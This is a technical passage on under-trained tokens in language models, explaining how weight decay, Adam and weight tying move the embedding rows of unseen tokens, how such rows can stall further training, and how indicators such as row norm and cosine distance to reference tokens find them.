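The OLMoE result depends on weight decay acting on every row of E_in at every step. Liu and colleagues describe this as standard, but Muennighoff and colleagues write that developers commonly exclude embeddings from decay. Land and Bartolo found that the exact treatment of embeddings is often poorly documented, and had to get the details for several models from their developers.

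| Decay on E_in | Examples | Unseen row after training | What a detector can look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every row | OLMoE, OLMo v1.7 | Close to zero | A norm far below that of any trained row |
| Only on rows used in the batch | GPT-NeoX, Pythia | Starting value | A norm that is low but not near zero |
| None | OLMo v1, OLMo 2 | Starting value | Possibly nothing in the norm; OLMo v1 needs scores based on E_out |

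An unseen row ends up the same whether weight decay applies only to the rows of tokens in the batch or isn't used at all. Whether its norm stands out depends on the norms of the trained rows, and therefore on the initialization. Land and Bartolo found that a low norm was still a good sign of an under-trained token in GPT-NeoX and Pythia.

Suppose OLMoE's developers had used batch-only decay and the trained rows had still ended up with norms between 0.11 and 0.60. The unseen rows would have kept their starting norm of about 0.9, making them the longest in the matrix. A search for small norms would have missed all of them. A search for a tight cluster at the starting norm might have found them, but running it would require knowing how the developers initialized the model.

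The Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo and OLMoE, has changed its weight decay recipe several times. OLMo v1 had no weight decay, and v1.7 applied it to the embeddings. Muennighoff and colleagues compared OLMoE with and without weight decay on the embeddings, got slightly better results with it, and kept it for simplicity.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the next generation turned off weight decay for embeddings. Decay was making all the embeddings very small, and small embeddings can produce large gradients in the early layers. Runs with decay also had more sudden spikes, with a spike score of 0.16 against 0.092 without it. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a run with a decay of 0.1 on most weights and zero on both the embeddings and the output layer. Near-zero input rows will identify untrained tokens in OLMoE, but models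 trained without embedding decay should not have such rows.

Weight decay on every row may also affect how well a model learns rare tokens, since it shrinks their rows between occurrences. At OLMoE's peak learning rate, decay alone halves a row's norm in about 73 billion tokens of training. Land and Bartolo suggest that gentler training recipes may make under-trained tokens less harmful, but they knew of no systematic comparison in recent language models.

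### How common are near-zero rows?

Liu and colleagues examined 291 repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Most came from the 500 most-downloaded text-generation repositories in October 2026. They added base models from major families and a targeted set of gated models. Gated models carry information forward in a running state instead of relying only on attention, the mechanism Transformers use to get information from earlier tokens. Hybrid models combine a running state with attention.

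They applied Land and Bartolo's reachability test to every row with a norm below 10⁻⁶, trying each token alone and inside short phrases. They counted only the rows that passed, which excluded padding and unreachable tokens.

| Type of model | Repositories | With reachable near-zero rows |
|---|---|---|
| Tied, all types | 101 | 0 |
| Untied Transformers | 152 | 47 (31%) |
| Untied gated and hybrid models | 38 | 20 (53%) |

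Of the 190 untied models, 67 have such rows. None of the tied models do, as expected if gradients from the output side keep the shared row at a normal size. The tokens include fragments of Telugu and Basque words in Nvidia's Nemotron models, Mongolian words in Falcon-H1, and pieces of code ending in a carriage return in Mamba-Codestral.

The split between tied and untied models is more informative than the percentages. The 291 repositories are not a random sample, and many are not independent, because fine-tuned models inherit these rows from their base models. Of the 20 affected gated and hybrid models, 15 belong to two families, Nemotron and Falcon-H1. The higher rate among gated models is therefore weak evidence that their design matters, and the formula gives no reason to expect that it would.

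A model without near-zero rows may still have untrained tokens. Its developers may have switched off decay on the embeddings, as in OLMo 2, or applied it only to rows used in the batch, as in GPT-NeoX and Pythia. The audit found no reachable near-zero rows in any of these models. The run may also have been too short, or its learning rate too low, for decay to bring the rows close to zero. With half of OLMoE's summed decay, the unseen rows would have ended at about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, and the audit would have missed them. Tripling OLMoE's peak learning rate would instead take them down to about 10⁻³⁵.

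The weights alone are often not enough to determine which explanation is right. For example, all the untied Qwen2.5 models in the audit have reachable near-zero rows and none of the Qwen3 models do, but either a different decay rule or different training text could explain the difference.

Later training can also erase the trace. In the base version of Kimi-Linear, the markers that open and close a chat turn have near-zero rows. The audit found no reachable near-zero rows in the instruction-tuned version, probably because chat training used the markers.

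### Near-zero rows can stall further training

These rows rarely matter when people run a model, because ordinary prompts seldom contain the tokens, but they can matter a lot when someone trains a gated model further on text that contains them.

The problem starts with normalization, which divides the current token's vector by its root mean square before each layer. A small constant in the divisor prevents division by zero. If the vector is so small that this constant dominates the divisor, normalization scales the vector up by a fixed factor of up to about 1,000. The gradient flowing back through the layer grows by the same factor.

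In a Transformer, the gradient is normally multiplied this way only once. Attention in the first layer brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector has a normal size from then on. Many gated models instead multiply the information from earlier tokens by a gate computed from the current token. When the current vector is almost zero, the gate is too, and almost none of that information gets through. The vector stays tiny for several layers, and each one multiplies the gradient again.

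Liu and colleagues shrank the embedding of a token in the middle of a text and measured its gradient. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Transformer, the largest gradient value for that embedding stayed between 56 and 98. In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which has seven gated layers before its first attention layer, it passed 10³⁴. The gradient can also explode in a Transformer if the token comes first in the text with no beginning-of-text marker before it, because attention then has no earlier tokens to draw on.

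To prevent oversized updates, training software then calculates the overall size of the gradient and scales the gradient down if that size exceeds a limit. The calculation squares every value, and in 32-bit arithmetic the square of anything above 1.84 × 10¹⁹ becomes infinity. The scaling step then divides by infinity, which turns every gradient in the model into zero. In common setups the software raises no error, and the model learns nothing from that batch. Because the near-zero row is not updated either, the next batch that contains its token fails in the same way.

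When Liu and colleagues continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, only 62 of its 131,072 tokens had reachable near-zero rows. About 22.5% of the batches contained at least one of these tokens, and 19.8% of all steps were lost. Their samples of English web text, code and mathematics did not trigger the problem.

Their remedy limits the embedding gradient separately from the rest of the model. This eliminated the lost steps and reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 13.44 to 13.04 on a Telugu test set, averaged over three runs. It also let the near-zero rows recover, starting with the first update. For new models, they recommend switching off decay on the input embeddings.

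The failure is more severe in some model architectures than in others. Falcon-H1 runs attention and gated layers side by side, so some information from earlier tokens always gets through. During training on Mongolian, its gradients reached only about 10⁶, which suppressed updates on about 12 of 1,000 steps.

### Rows that shrank by accident

Weight decay can also alter rows that developers want to leave unchanged. In *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B*, Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) added 32,000 tokens for eight Indian languages to an existing untied model. They first wanted to train only the new rows, so they set the gradients of the old rows to zero. This gave the old input rows the same zero gradient as the input rows of tokens that never appear.

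The old rows still drifted by about 4% over 8,000 iterations, which Benki and colleagues traced to AdamW's weight decay. By the formula, a 4% shrinkage over that many steps corresponds to an average $\eta_t\lambda$ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. With a typical decay of 0.1, the learning rate would have averaged about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is plausible for this kind of training. Benki and colleagues prevented the drift by saving the old rows before each step and restoring them afterwards.

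The training loss looked normal during the faulty run, but the model's English scores fell to near-random levels. The drift probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because shrinking all the old rows by the same 4% preserves their directions and relative lengths, which seems too mild a change to do so much damage. After the fix, the English scores recovered only partly while the new rows trained on Indian-language text alone. They returned to their earlier level in a later run that included 10% English text. Benki and colleagues describe these runs as a debugging sequence, not a controlled comparison, so the share of the damage due to weight decay remains unknown.

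## What does training do to the output row of a token that is never the right answer?

The output row of an unseen token receives a gradient at every position in the training texts, unlike its input row. Training raises the logit of the correct next token and lowers every other logit, so every gradient lowers the logit of a token that is never correct.

### The gradient for one row

At a single position, let $h$ be the final hidden state, $e_i$ the output row of token $i$, and $z_i = e_i \cdot h$ its logit. If $t$ is the correct next token, the loss is:

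$$L = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$. The term $-z_t$ contributes −1 for the correct token and nothing for the others. With $y_i = 1$ for the correct token and 0 otherwise, the derivative with respect to $z_i$ is therefore $p_i - y_i$. Since $z_i$ is the dot product of $e_i$ and $h$, the gradient for the row is:

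$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

Gradient descent moves the correct token's row toward $h$ and moves every other row away from $h$ by an amount proportional to the probability that the model gave that row's token.

In the toy model used earlier, the hidden state was (2, 0) and the probabilities were 87.9% for " cat", 11.9% for " dog" and 0.2% for " SolidGoldMagikarp". If " cat" is correct, the gradients for their output rows are (−0.242, 0), (0.238, 0) and (0.004, 0). At a learning rate of 0.1, the row for " SolidGoldMagikarp" moves from (−1, −1) to (−1.0004, −1). The step is tiny because the token's probability is already low, but no later step will move the row back toward a hidden state.

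After $T$ such steps, the row of an unseen token $v$ is:

$$e_v^{(T)} = e_v^{(0)} - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{v,t}\, h_t$$

Here $p_{v,t}$ is the probability of $v$ at step $t$. The parts of the hidden states that vary between steps mostly cancel, while the part they share adds up. For example, if the hidden states alternate between (2, 1) and (2, −1), the token's probability stays at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, the row moves by (−2, 0) over 1,000 steps. The row of another unseen token with the same probability moves by the same amount, wherever it started. The rows of unseen tokens therefore come to share a direction, roughly opposite to the average hidden state.

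The match is approximate because the probabilities depend on the context. If an unseen token's row resembles the row for " cat", the model gives the token a higher probability where " cat" is likely, and training pushes the row hardest away from the hidden states in those contexts.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) traces this idea to two earlier papers. In 2019, Gao and colleagues described how the token vectors of language models crowd into a small region away from the origin, which they called the representation degeneration problem. In 2021, Biś and colleagues showed that most of this crowding is a shift shared by all the vectors, which spread out almost evenly in all directions once their mean is subtracted. They also derived the gradient above and named its consequence the "common enemy effect", because all the incorrect tokens move away from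 the same hidden state.

### Which contexts push rare tokens away?

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested the effect by switching off parts of the gradient. They trained a six-layer Transformer on WikiText-103 and split the vocabulary by frequency into frequent (30%), medium (50%) and rare (20%) tokens. Early in training, the rare rows separated from the rest, and then the other rows began to crowd together.

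They then froze the rare rows at their starting values. Rows across the whole vocabulary became more evenly spread, rising from 0.293 to 0.739 on their measure, where 1 is perfectly even. Perplexity barely changed on frequent tokens (16.58 to 16.48) but rose from 814 to 3,018 on rare tokens, as one would expect if the model cannot learn the rare tokens' rows.

Freezing a row removes its whole gradient, so Yu and colleagues next divided the gradient for a rare token into three parts:

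- a pull toward hidden states where the token is correct
- a push away from hidden states where another rare token is correct
- a push away from hidden states where a more common token is correct

Removing only the push from contexts with other rare answers changed little, and the evenness score was 0.317. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high with the push from common answers active as with it removed. The researchers concluded that the push from common answers was the main cause of the crowding. Their proposed remedy weakens the push for rare tokens, and in a separate comparison it reduced perplexity on those tokens from 439 to 75 without changing overall perplexity.

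A token that never occurs gets no pull. Most correct answers are common tokens, so nearly all of the token's gradient comes from the push it gets when a common token is correct. Yu and colleagues found this push the most harmful, but their rare group was a fifth of the vocabulary, and they did not report separately on tokens that never occurred.

### Why the optimizer matters

The common-enemy account is incomplete, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out. At any position the many small pushes and the single large pull balance exactly, because the probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one token is correct:

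$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,h = (1 - 1)\,h = 0$$

Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so the steps also sum to zero. Individual rows move, but their mean stays where it started. This also holds with momentum, which averages past gradients. The common enemy effect alone therefore cannot shift the vocabulary as a whole.

Adam can, because it divides each weight's average gradient by the root mean square of that weight's past gradients. In an invented example, four tokens each have a probability of 0.25. A and B are each correct half the time, and C and D never are. The hidden state $h$ is always the same vector of length 1, and the probabilities stay fixed. The steps below are long-run averages along $h$, in units of the learning rate.

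| Token | Gradients | Average | Root mean square | Plain gradient step | Adam step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.75 or +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.56 | +0.25 | +0.45 |
| B | −0.75 or +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.56 | +0.25 | +0.45 |
| C | always +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| D | always +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |

The plain gradient steps sum to zero, but the Adam steps sum to about −1.11, so under Adam the mean row moves by −0.28 per step. Adam divides each token's average gradient by its root mean square. The gradients for tokens A and B partly cancel in the average but not in the root mean square, so their steps are less than half a unit. The gradients for tokens C and D never vary, so the division turns a gradient of size 0.25 into a step of one unit.

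Adam would also scale a gradient of size 0.0025 up to a full unit. If one unseen token is always ten times as probable as another, its gradients are ten times as large, but so is Adam's divisor, so both rows take the same steps. Unseen tokens should therefore move together more closely under Adam than under plain gradient descent. This follows from the update rule as long as the gradients are much larger than $\epsilon$, the small constant in the divisor.

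In real training the hidden states vary, and Adam scales the step for each value in a row separately. It takes nearly full steps on a value only if the matching value of the hidden state usually has the same sign. If the sign keeps changing, the average gradient is small compared with its root mean square, and the steps mostly cancel. The direction that unseen rows share under Adam therefore depends on both how large and how consistent the hidden states are in each dimension.

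Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured Adam's running average of squared gradients in several models and found it roughly proportional to token frequency. Adam would therefore scale up a token's gradients about 100 times as much as those of a token 10,000 times more common. This proportionality cannot hold at a frequency of zero, since an unseen token still has gradients, but it explains why rare tokens drive the shift.

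They also tested the cause directly by replacing Adam with Coupled Adam, which averages each token's running average of squared gradients over the whole vocabulary, so all rows again have the same effective learning rate. They trained GPT-2-like models with 125 to 760 million parameters, with three runs per setting. The norm of the mean row was 63% to 82% of the rows' average norm with ordinary Adam, and 1% to 3% with Coupled Adam.

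In four pairs of larger models, with 1.3 or 2.6 billion parameters, the shift was 40% to 45% with ordinary Adam and 3% to 14% with Coupled Adam. The remaining shift grew with model size and the amount of text. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tied embeddings cause it, but they did not test this. There is still strong evidence that Adam's separate scaling causes most of the shift, because removing that scaling almost eliminated the shift in the smaller models.

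### How far can an unseen token's logit fall?

Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, derives that the mean row moves at each step by exactly minus the learning rate times the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the average gradients and the factors by which the optimizer scales them. In the four-token example, the scaling factors are 1.79 for A and B and 4 for C and D. The covariance is 0.28, which matches the shift above.

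Kar tested twelve optimizers on a classifier with 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred. The six that should preserve the mean row, including plain gradient descent, Coupled Adam and Muon, did so to within rounding error. The other six, including Adam, moved it by at least 0.36. Muon is a newer optimizer that adjusts a weight matrix as a whole. Developers who use it usually apply it only to the hidden layers and train the output layer with AdamW, so the mean row can still shift in their models.

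The shift of the mean is separate from the change in an individual token's probability. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to an unseen token shrink as its probability $p$ falls. In a model with only one adjustable number per token and a constant softmax denominator, $1/p$ grows by about the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. With $\eta = 0.1$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 would reach 0.005 after 1,000 steps, which lowers its logit by only 0.7.

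Sign descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so every step has the same size. In the same example, it would lower the logit by 100. Kar proves that under sign descent the logit of a token that never occurs falls by exactly the learning rate at every step, however improbable the token already is. Other tokens share part of this fall, and that part does not affect the probabilities. Adam behaves much like sign descent for an unseen token, because the token's gradients keep the same sign and change slowly. Under Adam, the fall slows once the gradients become small compared with $\epsilon$.

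The problem is milder for rare tokens that do occur. When such a token is correct, its one large gradient raises the running average of squares, which shrinks the upward step. Until the token occurs again, the running average decays, so the downward steps are divided by smaller and smaller numbers. The upward and downward steps can balance only if the model gives the token a lower probability than its true frequency.

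Kar solves this exactly for RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of the gradient itself. The answer depends on $\kappa$, the gap between occurrences divided by the length of the optimizer's memory. If a token occurs at regular, long intervals, the ratio of its predicted probability to its true frequency is:

$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2} - 1)}$$

The optimizer's memory is $1/(1 - \beta_2)$ steps, where $\beta_2$ is the share of the running average of squared gradients that it keeps at each step. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the memory is 20 steps, so a token that occurs every 100 steps has $\kappa = 5$, and its predicted probability settles at 22% of its true frequency. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the same token would have $\kappa = 0.1$ and reach 97.5%. The learning rate makes no difference, because it scales the upward and downward steps alike. When occurrences are random, as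 in real text, the bias can be much larger. In one of Kar's simulations, tokens with $\kappa$ near 5 were predicted at about 3% of their true frequency.

Kar then trained a small untied language model on artificial text whose probabilities were known. Half of the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary never occurred in the text. The rare tokens in the table below are those expected to occur fewer than 0.05 times per batch. The last two columns are averages of natural logarithms, so a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7.

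| Optimizer | Mean logit | Log-probability of unused tokens | Rare tokens: log of predicted over true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.00 | −13.5 | −0.22 |
| Coupled Adam, $\beta_2$ = 0.95 | 0.00 | −13.2 | −0.18 |
| Adam, $\beta_2$ = 0.999 | −8.45 | −21.7 | −0.06 |
| AdamW, $\beta_2$ = 0.95, weight decay 0.1 | −16.04 | −20.5 | −2.25 |
| Adam, $\beta_2$ = 0.95 | −46.83 | −27.4 | −2.72 |

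With gradient descent, an unused token typically had a probability of about one in a million. With Adam at $\beta_2 = 0.95$, it was about one in a trillion. The longer memory of $\beta_2 = 0.999$ removed the bias against rare tokens but still left unused tokens thousands of times less probable than gradient descent did. Weight decay reduced the push but did not stop it. Gradient descent has no such bias, so its −0.22 is probably due to incomplete training. Differences smaller than 0.22 in the last column therefore mean little.

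These results suggest that Adam makes unseen tokens easier to find in E_out, because it separates them further from tokens that appear in the training text. The bias could also make some rare tokens look like unseen ones. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and OLMoE's batch size of 4.2 million tokens, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 for tokens that occur less than once in 84 million. A token at that threshold would still occur about 61,000 times in a run of OLMoE's length. However, this is only an extrapolation from a small artificial model, and Kar leaves open whether the bias is measurable in large language models.

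### Which shifts leave the predictions unchanged?

Adding the same vector $u$ to every output row adds $u \cdot h$ to every logit. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same. In an untied model, the mean of the output rows can therefore take any value without affecting predictions.

In the toy model, the output rows were (2, 1) for " cat", (1, 2) for " dog" and (−1, −1) for " SolidGoldMagikarp". Subtracting their mean, (0.67, 0.67), from each row gives (1.33, 0.33), (0.33, 1.33) and (−1.67, −1.67). For the hidden state (2, 0), the logits change from 4, 2 and −2 to 2.67, 0.67 and −3.33, but the probabilities stay at 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. The subtraction also changes the " SolidGoldMagikarp" row from the shortest, with a norm of 1.41 against 2.24 for the other two, to the longest, with a norm of 2.36 against 1.37.

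The norm of a row in an untied E_out therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of origin, so a search for short or long rows can give opposite results for two models that make identical predictions. Distances between rows do not depend on the origin, and neither do distances from the centroid, which moves with the rows.

Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, base a training method on this property. After every optimizer step, they subtract the mean row from all the output rows. In exact arithmetic, an untied model trained without weight decay would learn the same thing with or without the subtraction, because it also leaves the gradients unchanged. But computers round numbers, and larger logits lose more precision. In one of their examples, one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128. Rounding the first to 128 lowers its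 token's probability from 14.2% to 9.1%.

Centering was tested on tied and untied models with 16 to 221 million parameters, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Each model trained on 13.1 billion tokens. The measure for each model size was how far the test loss exceeded its best value, averaged across the learning rates. In untied models this excess was between 0.31 and 0.51 with ordinary training, and between 0.03 and 0.06 with centering. Limiting the size of the logits directly did about as well, while weight decay helped much less. Results for tied models were similar.

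The experiments show that a common shift can destabilize training at high learning rates, even though it does not change predictions in exact arithmetic. They do not measure how centering affects unseen tokens. Centering moves every row by the same amount, so it cannot bring an unseen row closer to the others.

Common shifts are harmless, with several exceptions. Kar notes that weight decay and extra penalties on the logits are exceptions during training, since both depend on where the origin is. Some models also pass their logits through a curve that keeps them within a fixed range, so the shift changes the differences between the final logits, and therefore the predictions. The most important exception for finding under-trained tokens is tying, because a shift of the shared matrix also changes every vector that the model reads.

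### What tying changes

In a tied model, the shared row receives gradients from both the input and output sides of the network. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) trained a tied one-billion-parameter OLMo model and measured the gradients from each side over the first 1,000 steps. The output side accounted for about 70% of the total.

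They also compared finished models by fitting a linear map between their embedding matrices and then measuring the average cosine similarity between corresponding rows. The tied matrix of OLMo-1B was closer to the output matrix of a later, untied version (0.719) than to its input matrix (0.525). The two models had trained on different versions of the same dataset, so tying was not the only difference. Comparing tied GPT-Neo with untied Pythia gave a similar result, with 0.637 for the output matrix and 0.507 for the input matrix.

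To test whether the stronger output gradients were the cause, Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input gradients by five in a new run. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222 and similarity to the output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but small. With only one run per setting, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

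An unseen token's input gradient is always zero, so its entire gradient comes from the output side. Lopardo and colleagues don't examine unseen tokens separately, but this follows from the two gradient formulas. The shared row then moves against the hidden states, as an output row in an untied model does, which is why weight decay doesn't shrink it to almost nothing.

For a rough comparison, suppose a value in the row receives a full Adam step in the same direction every time. It moves by $\eta$ per step, while weight decay shrinks it by $\eta\lambda$ times its current size. The two balance only when the value reaches $1/\lambda$, which is 10 for a typical decay of 0.1, whereas OLMoE's starting values had a standard deviation of 0.02. Real pushes are less consistent, and $\epsilon$ eventually weakens them, so values will normally stay far below 10. Still, decay is unlikely to bring a row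 close to zero while even a few of its values receive a steady push.

A tied model uses the same row for input and output, so when a prompt contains an unseen token, the model's input is the row that training has pushed away from the hidden states. If the common direction leaves several unseen tokens with nearly the same row, the model has little information to distinguish them. Unseen tokens would also be hard to distinguish in an untied model that applied decay to every input row, but because their vectors would all be close to zero.

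The norms of tied rows are harder to predict. Lopardo and colleagues found that after 10,000 steps, norms in both the tied matrix and the untied output matrix rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in their sample, then fell for the most common tokens. The rarest tokens had short rows. In the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained, the correlation between row norm and frequency was between −0.41 and −0.66 with ordinary Adam and between +0.69 and +0.87 with Coupled Adam.

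The two sets of results can both be true, because a correlation with raw frequency depends heavily on a few extremely common tokens and can be negative even if the rarest tokens also have short rows. The correlation still shows that changing only the optimizer can reverse the overall relationship between norm and frequency in a tied model.

### How far does this explain the centroid pattern?

The gradient formula is exact, and experiments support the claims that Adam contributes to the common shift and that output gradients dominate in tied models. None of those experiments measured the odd tokens in GPT-J, GPT-2 small or GPT-2 XL, so applying their results to the 2023 observations is an inference.

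The common shift cannot explain those observations, because it doesn't change distances from the centroid. The explanation has to come from how the odd rows move relative to the others. One can think of an ordinary output row as the sum of a shared part, which comes from the pushes that nearly all tokens receive, and an individual part, which comes from the contexts where its token is correct. An unseen token has only the shared part and whatever remains of its random starting value. If the shared part were the same for every token and the individual parts averaged out to zero, the centroid would lie at the shared part, and the unseen tokens would lie close to it.

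This would be consistent with the odd tokens near the centroid of GPT-2 small, a tied model. But the shared part is not the same for every token. In the four-token example, Adam moved the unseen tokens by −1 while the mean moved by −0.28, so they moved past the centroid. If ordinary rows lie at a distance of 1 from the centroid, unseen rows are still among the closest when they are 0.3 past it, but are the farthest when they are 2 past it.

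Different amounts of overshoot could therefore produce both the pattern in GPT-2 small and its reversal in GPT-2 XL. However, this explanation does not predict which outcome a model will show, since it fits either one. It is also unclear why the larger model would overshoot more, and the experiments described above do not test the reversal.

In GPT-2 small, some of the odd tokens are among the closest to the centroid and others are among the farthest. If both groups were equally rare in training, training should have pushed them to similar positions. Different frequencies might explain the split, but testing this would require comparing the tokens' counts with their positions.

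In the GPT-2 models, the final normalization layer adds the same fixed vector to every hidden state. Training pushes the output row of a token that is never the right answer away from every hidden state, so the row should also tend to end up with a negative dot product with that vector. This is a prediction from the gradient formula, not a measurement.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that scaling every GPT-2 small row to the same length reduces the influence of tokens that are hard to interpret, which implies that many of these tokens have long rows. Subtracting the mean row (the centroid) before scaling preserves statistical properties related to how likely the model is to produce each token, so the directions of the rows from the centroid carry this information. These measurements come from a finished model and do not show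 how the rows reached their positions. They also fit the odd tokens far from the centroid better than the ones near it.

GPT-J has separate input and output matrices, and the 2023 distances probably describe the input matrix. If so, the output gradient does not explain the pattern, and the more likely cause is the decay of unused input rows. Rows that have shrunk almost to zero all lie at nearly the same distance from the centroid, which is the centroid's norm. The three odd tokens listed for GPT-J are at almost exactly the same distance from the centroid.

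This explanation holds only if GPT-J's developers applied weight decay to unused input rows. It also implies that the odd tokens have the smallest norms in the matrix, an idea that Rumbelow and Watkins considered and rejected. If they rejected it for GPT-J as well as GPT-2, decay to almost zero cannot be the explanation. Anyone with the weights could settle this by calculating the norms in both of GPT-J's matrices.

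A similar check could narrow down the explanations for GPT-2 XL. If the odd rows stayed near their random starting values, as Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, they should lie in unrelated directions from the centroid. If the output gradient pushed them past the centroid, they should lie in nearly the same direction from it, roughly opposite to the average hidden state. The published distances cannot distinguish between these explanations because they don't include direction.

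## How do the later indicators score every token in a vocabulary?

The 2023 search measured each token's distance from the centroid of the vocabulary, which worked for GPT-J but failed for GPT-2 XL. Land and Bartolo instead chose a score to suit how a model trains its embeddings. For most untied models, the score is the length of the token's input row. For tied models, it is the distance from the token's row to the rows of tokens known to be unused. In both cases, the tokens with the lowest scores are the most likely to be under-trained.

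### The procedure

1. **Sort the tokens into classes.** Run the reachability test on each token. The test cannot check tokens that hold only some of a character's bytes. These are partial UTF-8 sequences, named after the standard text encoding, which stores a character as one to four bytes. Control symbols, whose names usually stand in angle or square brackets, go on a separate list of special tokens.
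2. **Set aside the partial UTF-8 sequences and the unreachable tokens.** The last step needs a prompt that contains the token, and ordinary text cannot supply one for these.
3. **Choose the indicator.** Use the norm of the input row if the model is untied, and the distance from reference tokens if it is tied.
4. **Rank the remaining tokens** from the lowest score to the highest.
5. **Pass the lowest 2% to verification**, which uses prompts to test whether the model can output each token.

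Step 2 removes tokens only from the list of candidates. Many of the removed tokens are under-trained too, and some make good reference tokens in step 3.

The 2% in step 5 limits the number of tokens tested, because testing is slow. For a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, it allows about 5,100 tests. It does not estimate how many tokens are under-trained, which can depend heavily on the tokenizer. *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) trained small models on program code with ten different tokenizers and tested the 646 lowest-scoring tokens of each. With ordinary BPE, 640 of the 646 failed. With the best of the paper's modified tokenizers, which give less weight to strings found in only a few code repositories or programming languages, 44 failed.

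The cutoff was generous for the modified tokenizer but probably too strict for ordinary BPE, where 99% of the tested tokens failed and more failing tokens are likely to lie just above the cutoff. Chizhov and colleagues also found that deleting the 2,000 lowest-scoring tokens from the ordinary tokenizer did not worsen its compression of code. The true drop may therefore be larger than the one from 640 to 44.

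### The three formulas

For an untied model, the indicator for token $i$ is the norm of its input row:

$$s_{\text{norm}}(i) = \|E_{\text{in},i}\|$$

This works where weight decay has shrunk the unused rows. In a tied model, the rows of unseen tokens tend to share a direction instead, so the method needs an estimate of that direction. It takes a set $R$ of reference tokens and averages their rows:

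$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} E_{\text{out},r}$$

The indicator is the cosine distance between this mean and the token's own row:

$$s_{\cos}(i) = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{out},i}\cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|E_{\text{out},i}\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

The Euclidean version measures the straight-line distance instead:

$$s_{\text{euc}}(i) = \|E_{\text{out},i} - u_{\text{ref}}\|$$

Suppose a tied model has two reference tokens with the invented rows (−2.2, 1.8) and (−2.0, 2.0). Their mean, $u_{\text{ref}}$, is (−2.1, 1.9). The table shows the scores of three other tokens against this mean.

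| Row | Norm | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1.9) | 2.76 | 0.0003 | 0.10 |
| (3, 1) | 3.16 | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| (−0.21, 0.19) | 0.28 | 0 | 2.55 |

For the first row, the dot product with $u_{\text{ref}}$ is 4.2 + 3.61 = 7.81 and the product of the two norms is about 7.8123, so the cosine distance is 0.0003. For the second, the dot product is −6.3 + 1.9 = −4.4 and the product of the norms is 8.96, so the cosine distance is 1 + 0.49 = 1.49. Both distances separate the two tokens easily, although the norms of their rows are nearly the same.

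The two distances differ on the third row, whose vector points in the same direction as $u_{\text{ref}}$ but is only a tenth as long. Cosine distance puts it at the top of the list of suspects, while Euclidean distance puts it halfway to the ordinary token. If training has pushed two unused tokens in the same direction by different amounts, cosine distance will find both. But it ignores length, which can also be informative.

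Land and Bartolo's software package, magikarp, computes both distances. Chizhov and colleagues plotted one against the other for three published code models and ranked tokens by how close they were to (0, 0). Such a combined score depends on the units. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, but Euclidean distance has no upper limit, so it can dominate the score. For the row (3, 1), the combined distance is √(1.49² + 5.18²) = 5.39, only slightly more than the Euclidean distance.

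### Where reference tokens come from

Reference tokens must be ones that cannot have appeared in the training text. Padding rows are the simplest source. Matrix operations run faster when the dimensions are round numbers, so training software often adds rows that belong to no token. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a report on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, says that the Megatron training framework pads the vocabulary to a multiple of 128. Under that rule, GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would get 47 extra rows, bringing the total to 50,304.

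Reserved tokens are another source. Developers often include these placeholders in the vocabulary so that they can assign them a meaning later without resizing the matrices. Chizhov and colleagues used reserved tokens for CodeGemma, padding rows for Qwen2.5 Coder and, for StarCoder2, unused tokens that Land and Bartolo had already listed.

A third source is the UTF-8 encoding. Byte-level tokenizers have a token for each of the 256 possible bytes so that they can represent any character. Thirteen of these bytes never occur in valid UTF-8. Two of them, C0 and C1 in hexadecimal, could only begin a two-byte encoding of a character that must be stored in one byte. The other eleven, F5 to FF, would begin characters beyond the Unicode range.

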